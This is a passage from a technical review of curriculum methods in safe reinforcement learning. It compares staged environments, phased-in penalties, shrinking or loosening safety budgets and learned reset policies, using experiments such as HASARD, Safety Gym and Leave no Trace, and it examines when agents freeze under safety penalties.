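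The experiments used the last two practice tasks and the full target as final tasks for agents using PPO-Lagrangian. In each case, regret was lower than with direct training or a fixed timetable for the same sequence. Most of the improvement came from avoiding an early burst of violations. Return was slightly lower than with direct training, but the agents reached the goal within the cost limit about as often.

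However, some agents never reached the target task. Most agents reached it with PPO-Lagrangian and with a method that ends an episode when the agent exceeds its budget, but not with the other two algorithms, CUP and FOCOPS. An agent that stays on an easy task has not frozen, but it has not learned the target task either, and its regret may be low simply because it never faces that task.

A designer could let such agents advance by lowering the requirement over time. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on CURROT, describes a return threshold that decreases during training. This risks moving an agent to harder tasks before it is ready, which the strict threshold was meant to prevent. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) pace the constraint itself, tightening it gradually as the agent learns.

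### Seeking out risky tasks later

A competent agent may benefit from more practice in dangerous conditions. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, train a neural network to predict the future safety cost of a simulated four-legged robot. The curriculum then gives the robot more practice on terrain where the worst predicted outcomes are bad. This is the opposite of SCG's first phase, but the extra practice begins only after an ordinary curriculum has reached its hardest terrain level, and the extra falls are harmless because they happen in simulation.

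In a test weighted towards difficult terrain, the robots failed in 4.8 per cent of episodes, averaged over six seeds. The failure rate was 6.2 per cent with a curriculum that favoured terrain where the robot was improving, and 8.8 per cent with the standard progression. The reward and learning algorithm were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the choice of training conditions.

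In the test, an episode fails only if the robot's torso touches something, and succeeds if the robot lasts 40 seconds. A robot that stood still throughout would therefore succeed, even if commanded to walk. The reward for following speed commands makes this unlikely, but the success rate alone cannot rule it out.

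## Experiments with hand-designed difficulty levels

Koprulu and colleagues showed that algorithms choosing tasks by reward alone can place them inside hazards. A designer who knows where the hazards are can avoid this by fixing the order of the tasks by hand. In the experiments below, the environment gets harder at each level, while the rule for penalising danger stays the same.

### Three levels in Doom

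In HASARD, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy also trained PPOPID, the algorithm with a damped adaptive multiplier, for 100 million steps on each of a task's three levels in turn, and compared this with training it for 300 million steps on Level 3 alone. Each entry below gives the reward on Level 3, then the cost. The budget was 5 in both tasks.

| Training | Remedy Rush | Collateral Damage |
|---|---|---|
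| PPOPID, Level 3 only, 300 million steps | 6.65 / 3.89 | 11.46 / 5.29 |
| PPOPID, three levels, 300 million steps | 18.82 / 4.90 | 15.32 / 5.22 |
| PPOPID, Level 3 only, 500 million steps | 13.51 / 5.14 | 14.51 / 4.97 |
| Human players, ten episodes | 36.91 / 4.22 | 16.40 / 4.99 |

For the same number of steps, the curriculum nearly tripled the reward in Remedy Rush and raised it by a third in Collateral Damage. Both agents stayed within the budget in Remedy Rush, but in Collateral Damage they exceeded it by 6 per cent without the curriculum and 4 per cent with it.

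With the curriculum, reward per unit of cost rose from 1.7 to 3.8 in Remedy Rush and from 2.2 to 2.9 in Collateral Damage, so the agents had become more skilful as well as bolder.

In Remedy Rush, part of that skill was finding night-vision goggles. The lights go out on Level 3, and the agent trained there directly had trouble finding the goggles, so it moved only during the brief periods of light. The other agent had learned on an easier level to look for them. In Collateral Damage, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy describe the directly trained agent as overly conservative because it avoided the calculated risks that a high score requires. Neither directly trained agent froze completely, since both earned some reward and incurred some cost.

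### Stuck or slow

The 500-million-step runs suggest that the directly trained agents were still learning, but slowly. With 200 million more steps, the reward in Remedy Rush doubled, which closed 56 per cent of the gap to the curriculum, and 79 per cent of the gap closed in Collateral Damage. At the same rate of improvement, direct training would catch up after about 655 million steps in Remedy Rush and 553 million in Collateral Damage. These estimates are rough because learning usually slows down and the longer runs come from a separate experiment.

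The remaining difference in Collateral Damage, about 6 per cent, could be due to chance. In the robot benchmark CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues measured how much final scores vary between training runs. With five seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval still extended about 22 per cent on either side of the mean.

A better penalty rule may work as well as easier levels. Yu and colleagues recalculate the multiplier from each batch of episodes instead of adjusting it in small steps. They add the average cost to a second average that gives more weight to high-scoring episodes, and apply a penalty only if the sum exceeds the budget. An agent that incurs no cost therefore has no penalty at the next update. By contrast, the plain update rule in the earlier example took 140 updates to release a frozen agent.

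On Level 3, PPO with this rule and no curriculum earned a reward of 26.21 at a cost of 4.48 in Remedy Rush, and a reward of 17.60 at a cost of 3.52 in Collateral Damage. Both rewards are higher than those earned with the curriculum, although differences in training between the two studies may explain part of the gap.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy chose these two tasks because the large gaps in performance between levels suggested that staging would help, so the results show what it can do in favourable cases. HASARD's rewards are also fairly dense, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that almost never succeed. Tomilin and colleagues report that curriculum learning also helped on some of the hardest tasks in CRAX, which adds some support for staging.

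PPOCost, which has a fixed multiplier, would be a stricter test of freezing. It earned 28.21 on Level 1 of Remedy Rush, the easiest level, but almost nothing on the harder ones. If it kept collecting items after moving up from Level 1, starting on the easier level would have prevented a collapse that a fixed penalty cannot undo by itself.

### Three rooms for a mobile robot

*Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) tested hand-designed difficulty levels on a simulated robot. The robot has no map and must reach a target using distance sensors and the target's direction and distance. Its first training room contains only two obstacles. The next has a U-shaped wall that forces it to take a detour, and the last combines narrow corridors with closely spaced obstacles.

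Marzari and colleagues found that an agent trained only in the last room needed 6 million steps to reach a consistently high success rate. To make the comparison equal, they gave the staged agents the same total, split into 1 million steps in the first room, 2 million in the next and 3 million in the last.

One staged agent kept adjusting its whole neural network. The other locked (or "froze", in the paper's terms) the first of its three hidden layers after the first room and the second after the next room, so later training could not change them.

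| Training | Collisions compared with direct training | Rule violations in formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Last room only | – | 10.44% |
| Three rooms, all layers trainable | 0.8 points more | 9.42% |
| Three rooms, earlier layers locked | 10.1 points fewer | 6.86% |

The collision figures are averages over the last training room and five new rooms. They appear to be percentage points, since Marzari and colleagues also report that locking the layers almost halved the collision rate. The formal check uses software to examine whole ranges of sensor readings instead of individual episodes. It measures how often the network breaks five rules, such as going straight or turning right when an obstacle is close on the left. The agent with locked layers did best on four of the five.

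Both staged agents trained in the same rooms for the same number of steps, but only the one with locked layers had fewer collisions, so the order of the rooms was not enough to make the robot safer. Marzari and colleagues suggest that without locking, training in each new room overwrites part of what the agent has learned. The agent with locked layers also took longer paths, which may be because it learned to take detours early on and kept doing so after later training. The study doesn't include an agent trained only in the last room with its layers locked on the same schedule, so it is unclear how much the easier rooms contributed.

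The experiment is a weak test of whether the curriculum prevents freezing. The robot earns 300 for reaching the target, loses 100 for a crash and receives a small reward for progress. Even without the progress reward, attempts that end in either success or a crash have a positive expected reward if more than 25 per cent succeed. The robot also has no stop action, although it can turn on the spot. The directly trained agent exceeded 80 per cent success in the last room, so it did not freeze even without the curriculum.

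The staged agent learned faster. When the agent with locked layers first entered the last room, it already succeeded slightly more often than the direct agent, which had trained there for 3 million steps.

### A fixed timetable around hazards

Toonen and Simão tested a fixed schedule for their six practice tasks as well as the version that waits until the agent is ready before changing tasks. On the fixed schedule, the agent changed tasks after 10, 20, 40, 100, 300 and 700 training periods of 1,000 steps. Later tasks got more time because they were harder and required skills from earlier tasks.

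One experiment used the fifth of the seven tasks as the final task. Six algorithms trained for 1,000 periods each, either entirely on that task or with the first 100 periods on easier ones. Most had lower constraint violation regret with the curriculum and about the same return, so a fairly short period on easier tasks can make training safer. Two algorithms had a higher final cost with the curriculum, but both far exceeded the cost limit of 5 with or without it.

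On the hardest task, the success rate stayed at or below roughly 20 per cent with direct training, the fixed timetable and the version that advances only when the agent is ready. PPO-Lagrangian trained for 3,000 periods, with 2,300 of them on the full target task under the fixed timetable. Success required both reaching the goal and keeping the cost below the limit, so a failed agent may have avoided the hazards without reaching the goal, or driven through them and exceeded the limit.

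### What the designer has to know

A designer first needs to know which skills the real task requires and how to teach them separately. Toonen and Simão aimed to introduce one new difficulty at a time, such as a hazard on the straight line to the goal. They made each practice task as similar to the real task as possible and kept the agent's observations and actions the same in every task. Marzari and colleagues ranked rooms by how much area the obstacles covered and by the smallest gap between them.

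A level that looks harder to a person may not lower the score. In HASARD's Detonator's Dilemma, human players earned rewards of 31.54, 34.66 and 37.10 on Levels 1, 2 and 3, and their cost was slightly lower on Level 3 than on Level 1. PPOPID's reward fell from 26.51 on Level 1 to 20.84 on Level 2 and barely changed on Level 3. A single reward threshold for moving up would therefore represent a different standard of performance on each level.

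The exact order of tasks may matter less than including some easy ones. *Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network* (2025) describes agents that learn to stand still to avoid falling when a task is too hard. In one comparison, a uniform mix of tasks and a curriculum in reverse order both did better than no curriculum, with the uniform mix slightly ahead. The paper's method, which chooses tasks based on the agent's estimated skills, got agents past standing still.

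Choosing when to switch tasks also takes some knowledge of how the agent learns. Toonen and Simão based their schedule on small experiments that showed when an average agent stopped improving. They ended each practice task before that point, partly to save time and partly because too much practice on an easy task might lead to unsafe behaviour later. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that a lesson of fixed length can be too short or too long. Its agent moves on once a performance measure passes a threshold, and average final reward worked better as that measure than the number of steps taken.

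### When an easy level leaves out the hazard

Removing hazards is one way to make a task easier. *VLA-Stem* (2026), which adds a safety policy to a robot controlled by images and language, begins training without obstacles. By the last stage, obstacles move and the robot must sometimes wait for them to pass. The early stages also include a bonus for progress, and the reward weights change between stages, so the design combines easier surroundings with an easier reward.

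A level without hazards can teach the agent the wrong route. In the worked example from the first section, the reckless shortcut would be the best route without hazards. When the hazards appear, the shortcut causes 0.8 violations per attempt, but with a fixed multiplier of 1 the careful route is worth only 0.15 more than the shortcut, so the agent has little reason to change.

An adaptive multiplier creates a stronger incentive, but it reacts late. If the first level has no cost, the multiplier can be at zero when the hazards appear. With a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, it then rises by 0.035 per update while the agent keeps taking the shortcut. The careful route becomes better than the shortcut after 23 updates, and staying put becomes better than the shortcut after 193. The agent has the 170 updates in between to discover the careful route, and it keeps committing violations during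 them. If it doesn't find the route in time, it learns to stay put, so the easy level only delays the freezing.

Similar problems can arise when the constraint itself changes between levels. In CRAX's task for the six-legged robot, each level requires the robot to keep one more leg off the ground. A gait that relies on that leg may incur no cost on one level and a cost at every step on the next.

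A designer can instead keep the hazard and make the rest of the task easier. The first room in Marzari and colleagues' study already contains two obstacles. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* uses an arena with ten obstacles from the first lesson and adds other objects in later lessons. An untrained agent faces the penalty from the start in these designs, so success must be likely enough to make trying worthwhile. In the worked example, the agent had to succeed about 7 per cent of the time, which might be achievable if the goal is nearby.

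Training on later levels can also make the agent forget what it learned on earlier ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends continuing to train on some of the earlier cases and checking that the last stage covers the conditions the robot will face. It also warns against raising the difficulty so quickly that the agent no longer gets a useful learning signal. If the safety penalty is heavy, an agent without that signal may learn to stand still, even though it did well on every earlier level.

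## Experiments that phase in the penalty or tighten the constraint

A designer can also keep the environment fixed and change how much safety counts as training proceeds. The agent then faces the real hazards and the real goal from its first episode. Some methods start without a penalty and add it later. Others keep the constraint throughout but change the safety budget, usually by tightening it.

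### Learning the task before the penalty arrives

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, split the reward into terms for the task and terms for how the agent behaves while doing it:

reward = task terms + w × behaviour terms

Training starts with w at zero. At the switch, w jumps to its full value, and the agent keeps its neural networks and its memory of past steps. Each entry in this memory contains both the task reward and the full reward, so the agent can reuse old experience after the switch.

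One of the agent's networks chooses actions and another predicts their return. The second stage begins automatically once the predicted return has stayed above a threshold for 20,000 steps. In some runs the second stage never began, and in those runs the agent had not learned the task.

In one test, a simulated robot had up to 300 steps to drive past obstacles to a goal. It earned 100 for arriving and a little for progress along a planned path. The behaviour terms scored its speed, smoothness and distance from the path at every step. Freitag and colleagues left out a collision penalty because they had tried one and found that it mainly hindered exploration without improving the final policy. A crash still ended the episode, so the robot lost its chance of the goal reward. Robots trained in stages did better than those trained on the full reward from the start, and the advantage grew with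 w.

The same paper added a penalty for large actions to 15 standard control tasks. Under the heaviest penalty, agents without a curriculum did not learn some of the tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run. The curriculum helped most when the agent could learn the task but the penalty interfered with learning. It made little difference on tasks that need only small actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and it did not help on tasks that the agent could not learn even without the penalty.

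### Light and heavy penalties

For their 2026 study, Freitag and colleagues changed the formula to

reward = (1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms

At w = 0.25, the behaviour terms count a third as much as the task terms, and at 0.75 they count three times as much. The switch now comes when the task reward has stopped improving and the agent earns at least 1.5 times as much of it as a random policy. The second condition is meant to keep the agent from advancing before it has learned anything. After the switch, w rises gradually over 200,000 steps.

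The table gives averages over two learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, with three seeds each.

| Test | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3, four robot-arm tasks, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, w from 0.25 to 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, 12 tasks, w = 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |

In ManiSkill3, much of the improvement came from one task, in which the arm pulls a cube towards itself with a tool. The average full reward on this task was about zero without a curriculum, and the curriculum raised it to 0.23 with TD3 and 0.29 with SAC. The average over all four tasks rose from 0.282 to 0.349. Practically all of that increase came from this task, because gains and losses on the other three cancelled out. The average success rate rose by 35.5 percentage points. One task in four can add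 at most 25 points to that average, so success rates must also have improved on at least one other task.

Heavier penalties reduced success even with the curriculum. At a penalty weight of w = 0.75, success in ManiSkill3 was close to zero with or without the curriculum. The first stage is the same for every final weight, and the staged agents kept a success rate of about 100 per cent at w = 0.25, so the staged agents at w = 0.75 had probably learned the tasks and then stopped doing them once the penalty was introduced.

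Stopping may not have been a mistake. The penalty at 0.75 is nine times as heavy relative to the task terms as it is at 0.25, so an arm that hardly moves may have had the best policy available. Comparing the full reward of a successful policy with that of an idle one would show whether it did.

The mobile robot's reward has a similar ambiguity. Freitag and colleagues let each behaviour term range from −1 to 1 so that the robot would not learn to crash immediately. But positive terms also reward the robot for staying in the episode. At w = 0.75, ideal behaviour earns up to 1.125 per step, so nine such steps earn about as much as reaching the goal, which gives 10 in this version. With TD3, robots trained without the curriculum took smaller actions and had slightly longer episodes. Their average reward was a little higher than that of robots trained with it, even though those robots reached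 the goal at least as often.

The goal reward keeps its full value in both stages. When Freitag and colleagues let it shrink as w rose, SAC had trouble learning the task even with the curriculum, because collecting behaviour rewards had become the better policy.

These results are only indirect evidence about safety, because most of the penalties are for jerky movement and effort, and none is for collisions. Jerky movement can damage a real robot, but it has no clear limit comparable to a budget for accidents. The mobile robot also received a reward for progress, so its task was not a sparse-reward problem.

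### A reward curriculum that did not help

In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) trained a simulated truck to drive 2,200 metres along a motorway among 15 cars while minimising its total cost of operation, including energy and staff. Their curriculum added terms to the reward in three stages. According to Freitag and colleagues, Pathare's team found the curriculum largely ineffective.

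The penalties may never have stopped this truck from learning to drive. In a simpler reward from the same study, the truck earns up to 1 at every step for its speed, so it earns nothing while parked, and it loses 10 for a collision or a near miss. If the cost-based reward gave similarly regular feedback, an easier first stage could help little, as in the cart-pole task.

Pathare and colleagues cite a racing study that used staged rewards to teach agents first to race, then to overtake, and finally to drive fast while avoiding collisions. This curriculum sped up learning and improved the final policy.

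### Shrinking the safety budget

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep the constraint but set a looser limit in training than in deployment. They compare this to training rescue workers for freezing water, in which a person can survive for only three minutes. The workers might start in warmer water with a limit of 15 minutes and practise until they can finish the job in three.

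Shperberg and colleagues first used a small grid in which the agent has to cross at least five squares of cold river to reach the goal, and the budget is five. They trained agents with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian under this budget from the start, and both ended up staying where they started. This is clearly freezing, because the agent can reach the goal within the budget by walking straight across.

The budget was positive, so PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier could fall while the agent stood still, but this was evidently not enough. A likely reason is that an agent early in training exceeds the budget if it takes even one unnecessary step in the river, and the multiplier then rises again.

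Shrinking the budget gradually solved the problem with both algorithms. In the simplest schedule, the budget falls in a straight line:

d = (1 − p) × initial budget + p × final budget

Here p is the fraction of training completed. At first, an exponential schedule falls faster and a cosine schedule more slowly. Agents trained with either schedule also reached the goal within the final budget.

Shperberg and colleagues then tested the schedules in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. A car had to reach a goal, push a box or press a button in a crowded space. Training lasted 10 million steps, and the full constraint applied for the last 500,000. They ran each combination with five seeds. The second column below, calculated from the formulas, shows how much of the extra allowance was available on average during training. The other columns show how much return improved compared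 with a fixed budget, as a range across the three tasks.

| Schedule | Average extra allowance | Return with PPO-Lagrangian | Return with CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 42% | 10–300% higher | 3–30% higher |
| Linear | 50% | 20–600% higher | 5–60% higher |
| Cosine | 64% | 20–400% higher | 10–40% higher |
| Adjusted to the agent | Varies | 40–900% higher | 15–80% higher |

A 900 per cent increase means that the agent with a fixed budget earned a tenth as much. That low return is consistent with freezing, but an agent that wandered without finishing the task could score just as low. PPO-Lagrangian met the final constraint with and without the schedules. CPO often broke it either way, so its higher returns do not come from reliably safe policies.

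A looser limit does not help every algorithm. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated hands to play the piano under four fixed limits on power use. With CPO, playing was less accurate under the two stricter limits, but with another algorithm, CUP, it was least accurate under the loosest limit. None of the runs tightened the limit during training, but the results suggest that starting with a loose limit may be of little use to some algorithms.

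### When the agent learns the wrong route first

A second river map shows how starting with a loose budget can do harm. The final budget allows only one river square, and a dry path around the water leads to the goal. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both found this path when they trained under the final budget from the start. With each of the three fixed schedules, both ended with a policy that broke the constraint. The agents had learned to wade while wading was allowed, and tightening the budget did not lead them to the dry path.

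To correct this, Shperberg and colleagues adjust the budget to the agent's progress. Their teacher waits until average reward and cost have each changed by no more than 10 per cent between two consecutive periods. If the cost is within the current limit, the teacher sets the next one slightly lower:

next limit = current cost − (current cost − final budget) / episodes left

With a cost of 20, a final budget of 10 and 100 episodes left, the next limit is 19.9. If the agent has settled on a policy whose cost exceeds the current limit, the teacher adds noise to the agent's actions so that it tries something else. On the second river map, agents trained this way found the dry path with both algorithms. The method also gave the highest returns in Safety Gym.

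However, this teacher checks only that the reward is stable, so it does not detect when an agent has almost stopped moving. Such an agent would have a steady, low reward and very little cost, and the formula would move it straight to the final, strictest budget. The loose starting budget makes this less likely.

Tzannetos and colleagues instead set the cost budget according to the agent's performance. In their setting, a run earns reward only if its total cost stays within the budget, so a strict budget makes a sparse reward even sparser. Before each update, the teacher looks for a budget that is as close as possible to the final one but still lets the agent earn a minimum average reward.

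Suppose the agent makes ten attempts and reaches the goal in six, at costs of 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 12. The final budget is 3, and the teacher requires a success rate of 30 per cent. The teacher sets the budget to 5, because three of the ten attempts reached the goal at a cost of 5 or less. As the agent improves, the budget falls. If performance drops, the budget can rise again, which the schedules of Shperberg and colleagues do not allow.

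The teacher's rule works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. If the agent never reaches the goal, Tzannetos and colleagues say that the teacher chooses the loosest budget. By their printed formula, it would choose the final budget, since every budget meets a requirement of zero. The agent gets no reward in either case. Because breaking the budget only cancels the reward, an attempt is never worth less than standing still. This setting therefore tests whether a curriculum helps an agent find rare rewards, but it provides little evidence about agents freezing under a penalty.

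### From no constraint to no slack

In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) start training with no constraint and end with a strict one. Their budget, meaning how far a state may fall short of a safety requirement, is infinite in the first stage, finite in the next and zero at the end. In their experiment, three agents must cover three landmarks within 25 steps while staying at least 0.3 units apart. The required distance was zero for the first 30 million training steps, 0.25 for the next 20 million and 0.3 for the last 20 million.

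The first stage also helps the designer choose the penalty. If a violation is to be worse than any possible gain, a penalty at the very last step must outweigh the reward for the fastest possible finish. With discount factor γ, this gives

penalty > goal reward × γ^(fastest finish − time limit)

The unconstrained agents show how quickly an agent can finish. Ni and colleagues used a goal reward of 10, a penalty of 12.5 and a discount factor of 0.99. If the fastest finish takes three steps, its reward discounted to the start is 10 × 0.99³ = 9.70. A penalty after 25 steps, discounted the same way, is 12.5 × 0.99²⁵ = 9.72, just large enough to outweigh that reward.

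They also tried larger and smaller penalties after the first stage. A penalty of 1.25 led to more collisions. With a penalty of 125, the agents avoided collisions but failed more often to cover the landmarks. Learning the task in the first stage therefore did not fully protect the agents from an excessive penalty.

By the end of training, the full method did better than an existing method on collisions, coverage and speed. The existing method also used a different reward and did not end the episode after a collision, so the comparison does not show how much the schedule contributed.

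A penalty can also depend on the size of the violation instead of the time in training. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for staying below its budget and penalise it more the further it goes over. They warn that too large a reward for safety produces cautious policies that never reach the goal, so their formula gives the agent almost no extra reward for reducing its cost far below the budget. Unlike a curriculum, this rule stays the same throughout training.

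### Starting with the strictest limit

Sootla and colleagues did the opposite and loosened the budget during training. They had observed that agents with small budgets usually caused smaller bursts of violations early in training. In Safety Gym, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of five, using an adaptive multiplier with damping. Returns were about the same as with a fixed budget of 25, and costs during training were generally lower, though an initial burst of violations remained. The agents needed more training because they in effect learned a series of safe policies.

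Sootla and colleagues state that this order requires the task to be solvable at every budget in the schedule. On the first river map, for example, the crossing takes five squares, so a schedule that began with a budget of three would first teach the agent to stay put.

Sootla and colleagues also designed two controllers that let the method adjust the budget automatically. These tend to raise the budget when costs are well below it. A frozen agent would therefore get more freedom, whereas the teacher designed by Shperberg and colleagues would give it the strictest limit. Sootla and colleagues tested the controllers on a pendulum, so it is unclear whether the extra freedom would get a frozen robot moving.

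Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, also put safety first. A run succeeds if their simulated robot reaches a target within 15 steps without entering forbidden areas, so standing still counts as failure. Among policies that succeed with a probability of at least 0.6, they want the one whose successful runs use the least driving effort. They first train with a large weight on success, starting the robot from random positions. They then train it from its real starting position, and finally lower the weight until the success rate is about 0.6.

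They compared the resulting policies with nearly exact solutions from dynamic programming, a method that computes a policy from a known model. The trained robot's successful runs took 14, 14 and 32 per cent more effort than these solutions on three of the four maps, and 6 per cent less on the fourth. On one map, the trained robot took a longer route around an obstacle instead of going through a narrow gap in it.

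Schmid and colleagues suggest that the robot may choose conservative routes because its training starts from the safest policy. They did not train a robot in the opposite order to test this. The final policy also resembled what the agent learned first on the second river map, where agents that started with a loose budget kept wading. None of these studies compares the two orders on the same task.

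The same paper describes a case of inaction that no curriculum could prevent. In the usual version of the problem, the robot minimises its average effort over all runs, including failures. It only has to succeed 60 per cent of the time, so under the policy found by dynamic programming, it saves effort by giving up in some runs and staying near the start. On the simplest map, failed runs took an average effort of 0.96 and successful ones 16.38. Schmid and colleagues removed the incentive to give up by changing the objective so that failed runs no longer count towards the average.

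### Violations while the penalty is off

The drawback of training on the task first is that the agent has no reason to avoid danger until the penalty is introduced. In the earlier worked example, an agent without a penalty would take the reckless shortcut and commit about 800 violations in 1,000 attempts, compared with 50 on the careful route. In a simulator, these violations use up only computing time, so Ni and colleagues could let their agents practise for at least 1.2 million episodes before collisions counted against them.

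Violations on real equipment can cause damage or injury, so Shperberg and colleagues recommend relaxed training only where the designer has an accurate simulator or a safe place to practise. They also show how to limit the total cost in advance. If the budget falls at a constant rate and the agent stays within it at every stage, the average cost is at most halfway between the initial and final budgets. For the rescue workers, a limit that falls from 15 minutes to three allows an average of nine minutes per exercise, three times the final limit.

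The actual bound is higher because CPO can exceed its budget at each update, so Shperberg and colleagues add an error term for every episode. A designer who can tolerate a certain total cost can use the bound to choose the initial budget. This is impossible if training starts with no penalty, because nothing limits the cost of the first stage.

A loose budget could also be combined with protection. For future work, Shperberg and colleagues propose using their method to set the current budget while a teacher like Turchetta and colleagues' intervenes when the student is in danger.

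## Experiments with agents that learn to undo their actions

Most of the rescues described so far have to be in place before training starts. An agent can instead learn to undo its actions while it learns the task. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a forward policy to attempt the task and, alongside it, a reset policy to return the environment to its starting state. How far the agent may go depends on how well it has learned to return, so nobody has to design the stages.

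### How the two policies take turns

Both policies control the same robot, but they earn different rewards. The forward policy earns the task reward. The reset policy earns its reward in states that resemble the start, such as standing upright near the origin. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well the reset policy would do after that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort.
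3. If the estimate is high enough, the agent takes the action. The forward policy stays in control until an early abort or the end of its time.
4. The reset policy tries to return to the start and learns from the attempt.
5. If none of the last N attempts has reached a starting state, the agent calls for a manual reset.

Failing N times does not prove that the agent is stuck for good. A large N avoids manual resets when the reset policy merely lacks skill, but it wastes time when the agent cannot return.

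Value estimates are unreliable in places the agent has never visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of several value functions, each starting from different random settings, and compared their estimates.

The task reward does not penalize getting stuck, so the forward policy lacks the incentive to stand still that a heavy safety penalty creates. However, the early aborts can still keep it from moving.

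### How the permitted region grows

If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, its value is the probability of getting back. As an illustration, suppose an agent starts at one end of a walkway beside a drop, the goal is at the far end, and Q_min is 0.4.

| Proposed action | Chance of return at first | Chance after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Step to the middle | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Step to the far end | 0.33 | 0.57 |
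| Step off the edge | 0 | 0 |

At first the agent is allowed to go to the middle, but an early abort stops it from going further. Each abort gives the reset policy practice at returning from the middle, and its success rate there rises from 0.55 to 0.95. If the reset policy gets from the far end, one stage beyond, to the middle 60 per cent of the time, its chance of returning all the way rises from 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. This exceeds the threshold, so the agent is now allowed to reach the goal. Stepping off the edge remains forbidden however much the agent practises.

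This is a curriculum with no fixed point at which training switches stages. The reset policy has to return to the starting state from farther and farther away, and as it learns to do so, the forward policy can explore farther.

A threshold of 0.4 is still fairly permissive, since it allows a step after which the reset policy has an estimated 60 per cent chance of failing. Repeated attempts partly compensate for this. If the agent is not truly stuck and its attempts are independent, the chance that four in a row fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent.

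### Fewer manual resets

The first experiment used a small gridworld with a reward of 1 at the goal and squares that the agent could not leave without a manual reset. Raising the early-abort threshold, Q_min, from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. If the value is a probability, a threshold of 0 effectively turns off early aborts, so the experiment compares training with and without them.

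Eysenbach and colleagues then tested their method on simulated robots. In the pusher task, an arm pushes a puck to a goal and can knock it out of reach. In cliff cheetah, a running robot earns reward for moving forward along a 14-metre cliff and can jump off. They compared the method with standard training, which used a manual reset after every episode.

On the pusher task, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than the standard agent but eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. On cliff cheetah, it needed about a tenth as many resets and earned a much higher final reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that early aborts helped because the standard agent wasted practice time in states it could not escape.

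More caution often had little effect on reward. The maximum possible value in these tasks was about 100. Raising Q_min to 80 on the pusher task reduced manual resets by 33 per cent, with nearly the same reward.

Allowing more reset attempts reduced manual resets further, but it also lowered the pusher agent's reward. With one attempt, the agent needed 64 per cent fewer manual resets than with standard training. With four, the number fell by a further factor of 2.5, to about 14 per cent of the standard figure, while the reward fell by less than 25 per cent. On cliff cheetah, extra attempts brought manual resets close to zero without changing the reward.

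These results may leave out some failures. For the robot tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues ran five seeds and plotted the median over only those that solved the task. They state that in most experiments every seed did.

The pusher and cheetah also earn reward for partial progress, so neither tests whether the method helps an agent find a rare reward.

### Inserting a peg by learning to undo its removal

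Peg insertion was a better test of sparse rewards. The robot received a reward of 1 when the peg was in the hole and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for its movements. Eysenbach and colleagues reversed the usual roles of the two policies. The forward policy removed the peg, and the goal was to train the reset policy, which put it back.

Each round began with the peg in the hole. An early abort gave the reset policy control as soon as that policy seemed unlikely to succeed from the peg's next position. At first the aborts happened close to the hole, where even an unskilled robot can succeed by chance. They happened farther from it as the reset policy improved.

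Eysenbach and colleagues tested the result with the peg starting outside the hole, and only the joint method solved the task. An agent that practised only insertion, starting every episode with the peg outside the hole, never improved. The joint agent stopped needing manual resets after about a million steps.

This is good evidence that learning to undo an action can make a rare reward reachable. However, the joint agent started next to success, and its task became harder only as it improved. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages. It also has no irreversible states and no safety penalty, so the agent trained on insertion alone probably failed because it lacked information, not because it was too cautious.

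Learning to reset can help even when nothing can go wrong. In another task, an agent swings a ball on a string into a cup and earns reward while the ball stays there. An agent with only a forward policy and no resets eventually caught the ball and kept it in the cup, which earned the maximum reward. It never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup, because it had no reason to let the ball out and try again. When a reset policy was added to take the ball out, the agent learned to catch it.

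### When the safeguard keeps the agent at home

Early aborts can cause inaction. In the gridworld, Eysenbach and colleagues compared three rules for aborting when an ensemble of five value functions gives estimates below Q_min. The optimistic rule requires every estimate to be below Q_min, the realist rule requires the average to be below it, and the pessimistic rule requires only one estimate to be below it. Only the optimistic agent explored efficiently. With the other two rules, the agent failed to solve the task when Q_min was too high.

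The choice of rule can make a large difference. Suppose each of the five estimates for an untried action has an independent 30 per cent chance of falling below the threshold. The optimistic rule then blocks the action with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2 per cent, and the pessimistic rule with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

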